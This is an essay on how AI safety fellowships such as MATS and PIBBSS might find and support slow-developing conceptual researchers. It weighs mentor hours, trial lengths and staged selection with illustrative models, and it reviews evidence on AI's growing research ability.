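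Assessing applicants more closely takes hours that experienced theorists could spend mentoring. In summer 2026, MATS streams left 612 theory applicants unranked. Spending 20 minutes on each of those applications would take experienced theorists 204 hours, enough to give 20 more fellows an hour a week for ten weeks. Twenty minutes with a form probably wouldn't be enough. In the interviews that yams and colleagues did for MATS in 2024, the most widely agreed way to recognise a strong Connector was for several experts to talk with the person, usually over weeks. Even if only two experts spent two hours each with every applicant, assessing those 612 people would take almost 2,450 hours.

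One interviewee suggested a less demanding option: interview everyone who passes a first screen, and drop the tests and essays. Half-hour interviews with the 229 theory applicants who reached stream review would take about 115 hours. That's a lot of time for a few theorists, but MATS could plausibly find it. The change wouldn't help applicants whom the first screen had removed.

It's less obvious that mentoring takes too much time from the mentor's own research. Suppose a theorist spends 60 hours, or a week and a half of work, over fourteen months on a newcomer who has a 5% chance of becoming as good as she is, and no chance without her. If a successful newcomer goes on to do five years of research at her level, the expected return is three months of research. Reading drafts and writing references might quadruple her time to six weeks, but that is still less than the expected return.

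The mentor gives up more by spending the hour on someone with a 5% chance of reaching her level when other newcomers want it. If one of them has a 15% chance, she gives up nine months of expected research to gain three. So the argument from mentor time depends on whether there are better candidates and whether the program can identify them. MATS thinks that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. A mentor may believe she's choosing between 15% and 5% when both people's chances are really about 8%.

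*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field, finished in spring 2026, reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Many also accept under 3% of applicants. A program with an empty place can justify rejecting someone only if it thinks that accepting them would be worse than leaving the place empty. That's possible, because a struggling fellow can take up a lot of a mentor's week, but it's hard to judge confidently from a form. The review also suggests that programs lose many of the most promising candidates for fairly random reasons, partly because reviewers have so little time for each application.

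Research managers could take over some of the work. They help fellows plan projects and find people to talk to, and *Talent Constraints* points out that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher. But research managers are scarce too. According to *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd of MATS told 80,000 Hours that research management seems to be a substantial bottleneck. And a manager who kept a slow developer organised probably couldn't tell her that her definition of trust also admits a learner that will deceive her, so she would still need one of the few dozen people who could.

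### What employers want

Hardly any of the organisations in the 2024 interviews wanted another Connector. Safety teams at big AI companies had many experiments to run, so they wanted Iterators, MATS's name for researchers who test ideas quickly and well. Small nonprofits usually exist to pursue one founder's idea and had little use for a second person with ideas. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Academics rated Connectors more highly. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record, but a newcomer who needs another year to develop wouldn't qualify.

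In a later comment, yams wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten people to manage them and one or two Connectors. At that ratio, only 2 or 3 in every 100 hires would be Connectors.

Connectors also looked hard to develop. yams and colleagues pointed out that the experts a Connector needs to argue with are busy, and that many work in places newcomers can't easily enter. Training many Connectors would therefore take a lot of these experts' time and produce few papers in the meantime.

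Funders of independent researchers also had enough talented applicants. They preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new ones. Someone who left a program in 2024 with a promising but unfinished idea of her own had no obvious employer or funder.

yams thought this made sense for a young field, and recalled a remark of Paul Dirac's about physics in the years after its great breakthroughs, when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work." If AI safety is in that position, ordinary researchers can make a lot of progress, and missing an exceptional one matters less. But those physicists had a breakthrough to work from. Conceptual alignment researchers are still looking for theirs, and experimenters can't necessarily find it by running more experiments.

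One commenter on the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking companies how many chief executives they want. Every company would say one, and most would already have one, but their answers wouldn't tell you whether the economy needed more companies. This is a good objection, because small safety organisations often begin when a Connector wants help with a new idea. *Talent Constraints* cites MATS's figure that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. A hiring manager wouldn't count any of those jobs, since they didn't exist until the founders created them. yams said the study had deliberately avoided commenting on who should found new organisations.

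The objection is limited because founders need funding, and the funders in the study wanted fewer new directions. As long as they did, the field could need more founders but have no way to pay them.

Employers' views have shifted since 2024. In late 2025 they still mostly wanted Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Teichman thinks training people to set research agendas may be worth more to the field as a whole than training people to follow existing ones. Our mathematics graduate began reading about alignment in autumn 2025 and needs about eighteen months, so she would be ready in spring 2027, well within those two years.

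These are busy people's forecasts of their own future hiring. Someone asked whether the 2024 report had held up and was told that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the report's broad picture seemed right and the emphasis had shifted. AI companies still hire Iterators, while admitting that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years, but they now want people closer to a mix of Iterator and Connector.

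Other surveys suggest that employers want people who need little help. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers had most trouble finding people who can own and lead a piece of work independently. Employers also seem fairly happy with short programs as a way into the field. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run leading organisations suggested how newcomers could build their skills, and the programs they named most often were courses and fellowships, including MATS.

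So demand for Connectors could rise a lot without helping someone who still needs a year of argument and false starts. Each organisation would like to hire her once she's good, but would prefer that somebody else pay for the year. This familiar training problem weakens the case for choosing whom a program supports based on what employers currently want. A charity that trains researchers can pay for training that no single employer would fund.

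### Slow or stuck

A program might accept these misses because it is hard to tell a slow developer from someone who is stuck. After six months without a result, both may have forty pages of notes, three abandoned definitions and a plan for a fourth. A mentor who reads the notes carefully might see that each definition failed for a more interesting reason than the last, but she might also be overestimating her ability to judge this.

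The researcher may not know whether she is developing slowly or stuck. Nora Ammann, the PIBBSS co-founder who had watched intriguing theoretical projects fail, added in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS* that theorists without feedback from experiments can't easily tell what to try next or whether they're making progress. A theorist can feel productive for a year while stuck, because she doesn't have the failed training runs or disappearing effects that usually alert an experimenter.

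Ammann wanted PIBBSS to get very good at helping people through this stage. She described ideas using the scale engineers use to rate how ready a technology is. At levels 1 to 3, an idea needs quick revision and tough criticism, but few places offer them. By levels 5 to 7, its author has some early evidence that outsiders can assess, and other researchers have begun to discuss it. Her example of success was Adam Shai, who used computational mechanics to study what goes on inside AI models, though his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began supporting him.

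In month six, a reviewer could ask how much the idea has developed since month three, regardless of whether there's a paper. That might work for an economist who studies contracts between AI systems, because she could let AI agents trade and see which agreements hold up. It would be harder for someone whose work is mostly about choosing the right definition of trust. Several rounds of failed definitions may be real progress, but the reviewer would have only her own argument as evidence of it.

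Experts struggle to agree on unfinished research even when an experiment could test it. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 comparisons between pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. The researchers' initial scores matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% after the raters had discussed their scores and Anthropic had kept only those they felt strongly about. Reviewers would probably agree even less about a half-finished argument than about a proposed experiment.

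How much this matters depends on how many of the fellows without results will never produce any. Suppose 100 fellows have nothing to show after ten weeks, and 10 of them are slow while the other 90 will never produce anything. Each month, a slow fellow has a 10% chance of doing something that shows her ability. If the program keeps everybody for another year, about 7 of the 10 will emerge. The other 90 will have spent 90 years between them, or more than 12 years for each slow developer found. About 93 people will still have nothing to show, and only about 3 of them will be slow, so the program could stop then with less risk of losing a slow developer.

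Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 are slow. The same extra year would reveal about 36 of them, while the 50 who are stuck would spend a combined 50 years, or less than a year and a half for each success. Most program managers would gladly accept that. Assuming that one in ten is slow may be too pessimistic for fellows whose mentors want to keep them, but it's far too optimistic for rejected applicants in general.

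### What a wrong admission costs the person

Program managers tend to count false positives in stipends and mentor hours, but false positives also hurt the fellows. If one of the stuck fellows could earn $150,000 a year in industry, two years of alignment theory on $5,000 a month, the stipend MATS pays, would cost her $180,000 in lost income. She'd finish with notes that few employers can judge, while someone who fails at an experimental project has at least written some code.

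She may also have missed work that suited her better. A thoughtful person who can't find good definitions might make an excellent research manager, and the field is short of those. A program that turned her down at week ten and told her why might have helped her.

Supporters of longer trials can reply that a fellow is an adult who can decide for herself whether to take the risk of a longer trial. That's fair if she knows the odds, but published success stories make them look better than they are. A program that offered a second year could tell its fellows how many people in their position had gone on to do good work, but it would first have to keep records of what happened to those people.

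Strict screening doesn't save everyone from losing income and time, because some people carry on alone after a rejection and live on savings. They lose more income than a funded fellow, and they have nobody to tell them that they've been stuck for months.

### Whether there's time

Someone who needs three years to develop may not be ready until after AI systems have taken over the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered the result in a forecasting tool called the AI Futures Model, its median date for AI that far surpasses humans moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution because it assumes that a trend on eight tasks will continue and also holds for research at the leading AI companies.

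A person who starts in January 2027 and needs three years will be ready in January 2030, about six months before the first date and a year after the second. Because these dates are medians, she has slightly better than even odds of being ready in time on the original forecast. She'd be worth perhaps half as much as an equally good researcher who needs six months, and probably less because she'd have fewer years to work. Short timelines are therefore a reason to discount slow developers heavily, but not to reject one who might be ten times as useful as the person who'd get the place instead.

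Three years may also be too long an estimate. Kidd thinks the ideal program for Connectors would last 12 to 24 months, so a person who began one in January 2027 would finish between January 2028 and January 2029. Most of that range falls before even the earlier date. She wouldn't have to finish everything for her work to be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that partial progress can guide AI-assisted research later. Halfway through, she could hand over a careful list of definitions of trust, with the reason each one fails.

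Kidd values the speculative research that PIBBSS supports partly as insurance. He thinks it could be critical if AI systems can't do useful alignment research for us, or if human-level AI takes longer to arrive than he expects. If the whole field trained only people who could contribute by 2028, it would have fewer theorists in those cases. The insurance argument justifies supporting some slow developers, but not any particular number, and a small program might reasonably leave them to others.

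### Whether AI will find the questions

The organisers of AFFINE draw nearly the opposite conclusion from fast AI progress. They expect AI to keep improving fastest on problems that are already clearly stated and whose solutions a computer can check, like those in programming and technical mathematics. People who can find the right questions would then become *more* valuable, because the rest of the work would be held up until they found them. The organisers add that it's very hard to evaluate intellectual work you couldn't do yourself, so somebody still has to understand the problem well enough to judge what the AI produces.

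Mathematics fits the first part of this view well. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. But people had chosen the problems and stated them precisely before the model began.

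But one of the model's results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, did more than recombine known methods. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive structure. The proof uses neither of the codes she names as familiar, and she suspects a more natural proof also exists.

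AI can invent strange and useful mathematical objects when it has a fixed target, which should worry anyone who expects human theorists to remain the only source of new ideas. In conceptual alignment research, though, setting the target is much of the work. If somebody could write down exactly what a definition of trust has to achieve, a current model might find one in an afternoon. Aaronson thinks everyone in mathematics and theoretical computer science who cared about solving precisely stated problems is now in the same position as Moshkovitz. Moshkovitz imagines a possible future that would be heavenly for people with vision, because AI could check their ideas and carry them out.

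AI can sometimes state the problem as well. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some AI systems had come up with conjectures, proved them and checked the proofs with very little human help. But the conjectures may not be worth having. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, before the October proofs, that the company's Astra model wasn't "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics.

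Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment comes closer to testing a researcher's everyday judgement. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score in less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it was 2.3 times as efficient, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

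Their definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems, but they didn't test this. Every task came with a problem and a numerical score, and they deliberately picked tasks that gave quick feedback. Conceptual researchers have none of these. The result is strong evidence that AI will soon choose experiments better than most people, if it doesn't already, but we can learn very little from it about choosing definitions.

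In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) did test the choice of questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* compared AI models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is roughly what the AFFINE organisers would predict. But an AI that can't choose better questions than a leading scholar may already choose better ones than most newcomers to alignment on a ten-week fellowship.

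AI is also weaker than experienced researchers at judging proposals. On TASTE, the best model Anthropic tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the model beat chance by only about a third as much as the humans did. This supports the claim that people must still judge the AI's work, and it means a program can't yet hand its hardest selection decisions to a language model.

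In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to read the research available in 2025 and propose what to do next. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This offers human theorists only limited reassurance, because the test rewards agreement with the research community. The economist who thinks alignment researchers should study contracts would also do badly on it, as would anyone whose original idea took more than a year to catch on.

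*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. A theorist with those habits would settle on the first definition of trust that seemed to work and then defend it.

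Two other tests suggest the same thing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. AI as Normal Technology reaches a similar conclusion in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, but calls its findings tentative and plans to repeat the work with a larger sample and newer models.

This evidence mostly supports the AFFINE organisers' view of current AI. People still seem to have a greater advantage over AI in choosing questions and judging ideas than in work a computer can score. But a program deciding whether to support someone for eighteen months has to consider what AI will be able to do in 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results improved more slowly, doubling about every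 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at finding questions in conceptual alignment research. If the rate is close to the faster one, people could lose their lead before a slow developer is ready, while at the slower rate she would probably have some useful years.

Some slow developers are much more worth accepting than others, whichever rate turns out to be right. Suppose our mathematics graduate needs eighteen months to become good at proving theorems about agents. AI will almost certainly do that better than she can by then, so a program loses little by missing her. If she instead spends those months learning which definitions are worth proving theorems about, she could still be very useful in 2028. Programs can test mathematical strength quickly, and some select for it, but they don't yet have a quick test for the ability to choose definitions.

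## Would longer trials find more of them for the same mentor hours?

In September 2024, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that a program for training Connectors should ideally last 12 to 24 months, but he gave no data for that figure. At the time, MATS lasted 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension. Extra time wouldn't fix his other complaint, which was that the MATS curriculum and milestones mostly built scientific and engineering skills, while a Connector also needs practice at coming up with research ideas and spotting gaps in a field.

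Kidd was describing how long it takes to train a Connector. A program with few mentor hours also has to consider how many Connectors it finds per mentor hour, and with longer trials it can try out fewer people. No program has published the data needed to tell whether longer trials would find more, so all the numbers in the next three subsections are invented.

### Two learning curves

Suppose we could score research ability from 0 to 100, and that after t weeks a fast learner has reached 60(1 − e^(−t/6)) and a slow learner 100(1 − e^(−t/30)). The fast learner approaches a final level of 60 and covers about 63% of the distance to it in 6 weeks. The slow learner approaches 100 and takes 30 weeks to cover the same share.

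| Week | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 12 |
| 10 | 49 | 28 |
| 27 | 59 | 59 |
| 40 | 60 | 74 |
| 52 | 60 | 82 |

A reviewer who compares them at week 10 will pick the fast learner, which is the wrong choice if the aim is to have the better researcher after a year. The curves cross near week 27, so a trial would have to last over six months before the slow learner looked better.

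The reviewer can't see the rest of the curve, though. Someone with a score of 28 at week 10 might be heading for 100 or might level off at 35. A longer trial helps tell these two cases apart, but it uses mentor hours on both.

### What 600 mentor hours buy

Suppose a program has 600 mentor hours and gives each person an hour and a half a week, which is within the normal range. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows are promised at least an hour a week, and two or three hours are not uncommon in the Alignment Research Center's stream. At an hour and a half a week, a ten-week trial takes 15 mentor hours per person and a forty-week trial takes 60, so the program can try out 40 people for ten weeks or 10 people for forty.

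Now suppose 5% of entrants are capable slow developers, and that mentors recognise 20% of them by week 10 and 70% by week 40. With short trials, the program finds 40 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.40 slow developers on average, or about two in every five cohorts. With long trials, it finds 10 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.35, slightly fewer, because it tries only a quarter as many people and the higher recognition rate doesn't quite make up for that.

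If a program has B mentor hours, each trial takes c hours, a share p of entrants are capable slow developers, and mentors recognise a share r of those, the expected number found is (B/c) × p × r. Trial length doesn't change B or p, so a longer trial finds more of them only if it raises r by a larger factor than c. Here r rises by a factor of 3.5 and c by a factor of 4, so the longer trial would find fewer.

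This result depends heavily on the share of slow developers that mentors recognise at week 10, which nobody has measured. If it were 17.5%, short and long trials would find the same number. At 10%, the short trials would find 0.20 slow developers and the long ones 0.35.

The rule sets a higher bar for a year-long trial, the length Kidd considers ideal. At the same weekly rate, a year of mentoring takes 5.2 times as many hours as ten weeks. If mentors recognise 20% of slow developers at week 10, they would have to recognise 104% after a year to find as many per mentor hour, which is impossible. If they recognise 5% at week 10, they would need to recognise only 26% after a year. People may disagree about trial length because they disagree about how much a good mentor can see in ten weeks.

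Expert time that a program spends on each person regardless of how long they stay, such as an interview at the start and a careful review at the end, favours longer trials. If it comes to more than three hours per person, the forty-week trial finds more people for the same mentor hours in this example. At four hours, a short trial takes 19 hours and a long one 64, so the short trials find 0.32 and the long ones 0.33. Two experts who each spend two hours judging a fellow's work would take four hours.

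The program also wants to find people who develop quickly. Suppose another 5% of entrants are capable and fast, and mentors recognise 70% of them at week 10 and 90% at week 40. Ignoring fixed costs again, forty short trials find 1.4 of these people and ten long trials find 0.45. Even if mentors recognise only 10% of slow developers at week 10, switching to long trials gains 0.15 slow developers and loses 0.95 fast ones. That's worthwhile only if a slow developer is worth more than six times as much as a fast one. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* describes it as plausible that a few people in each cohort do most of the good. If so, trying fewer people also raises the chance that a cohort includes none of them.

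This is a strong argument against replacing all short trials with long ones, but it leaves open whether a program should keep some of its people for longer.

### Trying people out in stages

A staged program could use 360 mentor hours to take 24 people for ten weeks, and the other 240 to keep 8 of them for another twenty weeks. On average, 1.2 of the 24 will be capable slow developers. If mentors recognise 60% of those who stay until week 30, the number they find will depend on how the program picks the 8.

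If the program keeps the people with the best output at week 10, the only slow developers who stay are the 20% whom mentors can already recognise, so it finds 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 slow developers. If it chooses people at random, it keeps a third of the slow developers and later recognises 60% of those, which also gives 1.2 × ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.24. If it chooses people by their improvement and this keeps 60% of the slow developers, it finds 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.43, at the same 60% recognition rate.

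| Design, for 600 mentor hours | People who start | Slow developers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks for everyone | 40 | 0.40 |
| Thirty weeks for everyone | 13.3 | 0.40 |
| Forty weeks for everyone | 10 | 0.35 |
| Staged, keeping the best output | 24 | 0.24 |
| Staged, keeping people by lottery | 24 | 0.24 |
| Staged, keeping people by improvement | 24 | 0.43 |

A second stage with the wrong test is worse for slow developers than no second stage, because the program spends 240 hours on people it had mostly recognised already instead of trying 16 more newcomers. Choosing whom to keep by their improvement does best, but only by 0.03, and spending 50 more mentor hours on short trials would add just as much. To beat short trials, a second stage has to keep at least 56% of the slow developers while keeping only a third of everyone.

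That would be hard to achieve at week 10. Between weeks 5 and 10, the fast learner in the example gains about 15 points and the slow one 13, so a reviewer who compared only recent progress would still prefer the fast learner. The slow learner stands out because her progress has barely slowed. Her gain fell by 2 points from the first five weeks to the next five, from 15 to 13, while the fast learner's fell by 19, from 34 to 15. To notice this, a mentor would have to score each fellow three times, and any errors in the scores would add up. The mentor is looking for a difference of about 17 points, but if each score is typically off by 10, the mentor's estimate of how far a fellow's gain fell will typically be off by about 24. This seems consistent with Beth Barnes's experience that improvement is harder to assess than current skill, even after extended work trials.

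A longer trial makes the difference between the slow and fast learners clearer. Between weeks 10 and 20, the slow learner gains 20 points and the fast one 9. But 20-week trials for 24 people would take 720 mentor hours, more than the whole budget.

Neel Nanda's stream used a staged design in MATS's winter 2023–24 program. According to MATS, his candidates first followed a month-long remote curriculum that ended with a research sprint, and the results helped determine who went on to do research in Berkeley. A month may be long enough in interpretability, where experiments give quick feedback. In conceptual research, an early cut would disadvantage slow developers. At week 4, the slow learner in the example has less than half the fast learner's score.

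### How algorithms deal with slow starters

Machine learning engineers face much the same choice when they pick a neural network's settings, such as the size of the steps it learns in, before training it. They usually can't tell which settings are best without training a network with each, so they have to choose between training many networks briefly and training a few for a long time.

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) proposes using an algorithm called successive halving. It gives every candidate the same small amount of training, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one is left. In the paper's tests, it typically reached the same accuracy as simpler methods about ten times as fast.

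They also explained that an engineer knows each network's error will eventually settle but not how quickly, so she can never rule out that an unfinished run is the best one. An early comparison is guaranteed to rank two runs correctly only once each run's distance from its own final level is at most half the gap between the two final levels. In the example with two learners, the final levels are 60 and 100, so each learner has to be within 20 points of her final level. The fast learner gets there in week 7 and the slow one in week 49. Their curves cross long before week 49, but a reviewer who didn't know the curves' shape couldn't be sure of the order until then.

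An engineer using successive halving also has to decide how many candidates to start with. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) addressed this by running several versions side by side. In their standard example, the most aggressive version starts 81 candidates with one unit of training each and keeps a third at every round. The most patient version gives five candidates the full 81 units each and drops none early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes running this mix of versions as a hedge against not knowing how well early performance predicts late performance, which alignment programs don't know either.

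When Li and colleagues tuned a network to classify handwritten digits, a version between the most aggressive and the most patient did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On two of three harder image tasks, however, repeating the most aggressive version beat everything else. They advise engineers to use whatever has worked before, and to hedge when they have no experience to go on.

A program could hedge in the same way by spending 420 of its 600 hours on 28 ten-week trials and the other 180 on three forty-week trials, with no cut at week 10. On the original assumptions, it would find 0.385 slow developers, only slightly fewer than the 0.40 it would find with short trials alone. But if mentors recognise just 5% of slow developers at week 10, it would find 0.175 with the mix and 0.10 with short trials alone. The long trials would also produce some evidence about whom week-10 reviews miss,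 but very slowly. With three long places per cohort and 5% of participants developing slowly, it would take about seven cohorts on average for a long trial to include a slow developer.

The strongest evidence for cutting early comes from Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They sampled 200 settings for each of 17 datasets, trained each network for one pass through the data instead of the usual 100, then trained the best three fully and kept the winner. This took 500 passes for each dataset instead of 20,000, and the final network was usually about as good. They knew that early cuts can throw out slow starters, which researchers call short-horizon bias, and were surprised by how little it mattered.

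Short-horizon bias matters more in other cases. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, compared learning methods as they received more training data. Successive halving almost always picked the best or the runner-up among five methods whose learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often among five whose curves crossed frequently. *Improving Multi-fidelity Optimization with a Recurring Learning Rate for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022) found that for some image-recognition networks, the best settings pulled ahead only late in training, after successive halving and Hyperband might already have dropped them.

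Engineers normally vary the size of the learning steps on a schedule that spans the whole of training. That paper's remedy was to fit the full schedule into every round, which gave slow starters a better chance to show their quality before each cut and beat both standard algorithms. A conceptual program could try something similar. A fellow could spend two weeks proposing a definition of trust, looking for a learner that breaks it and repairing the definition, then do the same with another concept, instead of spending ten weeks on one large question. Her mentor would see several attempts at the skill that matters most and might recognise it sooner. By the rule above, raising recognition at week 10 from 20% to 30% would help a program more than any of the longer designs in the table. Shorter cycles probably wouldn't help someone who needs a year to reach a single insight.

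These algorithms have advantages that an alignment program lacks. An engineer can measure a network's error exactly and quickly, while two experts may disagree about a half-finished argument. She can also save a dropped network and resume training later, but a fellow who leaves at week 10 may take a job and never come back. Engineers have thousands of recorded learning curves to study, and nobody has recorded even fifty for conceptual researchers. The machine results show that the value of longer trials depends on how often people's learning curves cross, but they don't measure how often that happens.

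### The MATS extension as a longer trial

Of the options open to many newcomers, the MATS extension is the closest to a second stage. MATS reviewed the four-month extension it ran from April to July 2024, which accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Fellows generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week program and were still far from strong results. Many said the extension is often the only part of MATS in which they produce legible work. About 75% went on to publish something, even if only a blog post or code.

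This is good evidence that ten weeks is too short to finish research, even for people whom mentors already rate highly. It's weaker evidence about slow developers, because MATS chose the 36 partly on their mentors' endorsement and their research plans. Nobody knows what the other 14 would have produced with four more months. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end, and 18 answered the follow-up about five months later. Most MATS fellows also do experimental rather than conceptual work.

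The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months, so a fellow who gets the longest one spends about 14 months at MATS. That falls within Kidd's range, although a fellow with the shortest extension gets only about eight months. MATS has therefore fixed much of the problem Kidd described in 2024 for fellows who pass the review. But the review still comes at about the time the slow learner in the example has 28 points and the fast one has 49.

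### Less mentoring for longer

The calculations above assume that a mentor gives the same time every week. In the 2024 extension, mentors usually met fellows less often, and research managers partly made up for this with weekly meetings. Fellows found the managers more helpful than they had during the main program, partly because they saw less of their mentors.

Longer trials look much better if mentors spend less time with each fellow in later weeks. Suppose a fellow gets an hour and a half a week for ten weeks and then half an hour a week for thirty. The whole trial takes 30 mentor hours instead of 60, so 600 hours cover 20 people. To match the ten-week trials, the share of slow developers that mentors recognise now only has to double. If mentors still recognise 70% of them by week 40, the program finds 0.70 slow developers on average, and at 50% it finds 0.50, compared with 0.40 from short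 trials.

Thinner mentoring costs more, though. Twenty people for forty weeks is 800 weeks of stipends, twice as many as forty people for ten weeks. At $5,000 a month, the extra stipends cost about $460,000. That works out to about $1.5 million for each additional slow developer if recognition stays at 70%, and $4.6 million if it falls to 50%, excluding housing and office space. A funder who thinks conceptual researchers are extremely valuable might pay this, but the program would still find fewer fast developers than it does with short trials.

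If mentors rarely talk to a fellow, they might find it harder to recognise her ability, and she might also develop more slowly. Suppose that five times a year she makes a mistake only her mentor would catch, such as building on a definition of trust that lets in a deceptive learner. With weekly meetings, each mistake goes unnoticed for half a week on average, or two and a half weeks a year in total. With a meeting every eight weeks, each goes unnoticed for about four weeks, or about 20 weeks a year. Half an hour every week is therefore probably much better than four hours every eight weeks, although the mentor spends the same amount of time.

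Other people can catch some of these mistakes. The Alignment Research Center expects a typical MATS fellow to spend about a quarter of her time working with other researchers or learning about their work. But this takes up expert time that isn't counted as mentor hours, so the real saving may be smaller than it looks.

How well thin mentoring works also depends on why someone is slow. It suits someone who is waiting for one insight better than a late bloomer, who could easily spend those thirty weeks repeating the same mistake. In the 2024 extension, equal numbers of fellows felt that their output fell below, met and exceeded their own goals. Some also struggled with motivation and productivity, even though they had already passed a review.

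### The MATS Residency

The MATS Residency, which can last up to 24 months, offers the length Kidd recommended and uses very little of its advisers' time. MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* explains that advisers contribute mainly at admission and milestone reviews and don't supervise residents day to day. But the residency is meant for experienced researchers, and MATS expects them to be highly independent.

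The entry requirements are a little more flexible than this suggests. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* asks for a work sample, two references and a research plan, but not a doctorate, an extensive publication record or a background in AI safety. For the Anchor track, which offers up to two years as a staff researcher, a thesis can count as evidence of independent work. However, MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* asks Anchor applicants to know AI safety well already and to show that they can direct a research program. It suggests the Bridge track or a fellowship for people who mainly lack a legible record in AI safety, but Bridge is for experienced professionals.

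Our mathematics graduate would have almost no chance of getting into the Residency after three months of reading. She might have a decent chance after eighteen months if she had written several good essays on trust between learning processes. Steven Byrnes might have been a plausible applicant after his fifteen months of evenings and weekends. The Residency could therefore admit slow developers who get through the slowest part on their own, but it doesn't fund that part.

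Reviewers also assess residents after each block of research, which typically lasts 12 weeks. They look for "reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress", and advisers can make recommendations about continued support. If having little to show at a review can end someone's funding, a two-year Residency might work like a series of short programs, and residents would have good reason to choose safe projects. MATS seems aware of this risk. It tells Anchor applicants that it doesn't want an arbitrary writing schedule to get in the way of their research, and gives them a fuller review at 12 months. The Residency hasn't begun yet, so nobody can say how patient its reviewers will be.

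PIBBSS made a similar choice with its affiliate program, which offered six months to researchers who already had a strong record. If mentor hours are scarce, it makes sense to give the longest places to proven researchers, who need less supervision and are more likely to succeed. Successive halving would do the same. But this leaves beginners with ten or twelve weeks to earn more time, and slow developers are the least likely to earn it that quickly.

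The Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. A year at the lowest salary would cover a beginner's stipend at the fellowship rate for 31 months, which is longer than even Kidd's ideal program. So stipends probably aren't the main reason beginners don't get longer trials.

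## Do several entry points catch people whom one would miss?

A beginner who can't get one long trial can still try several short ones. Suppose each program has a 75% chance of missing a researcher who develops slowly. If she applies to three programs and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss her is 0.75³, or about 42%. If all three use the same criteria, they will miss her for the same reasons, and the chance stays at 75%. Extra entry points therefore help more when their selectors judge applicants differently.

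Real programs probably fall in between. Suppose half of slow developers have a decent essay to show, and each program misses these people half the time. The other half have no written work to show, and every program misses them. Each program still misses 75% of slow developers overall. Three programs together miss 56% and ten miss 50%, whereas ten programs whose misses were independent would miss only 6%.

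### How alike the routes are

Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment programs reject the same people, but there is good data from ordinary hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used the results to recommend people for each position. It used 555 models across 1,746 positions, but most of the games were the same for every position, and an applicant's results remained valid for 330 days.

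On average, positions turned down 42% of their applicants. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation, but 10% got none. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated people applying more widely and found that an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

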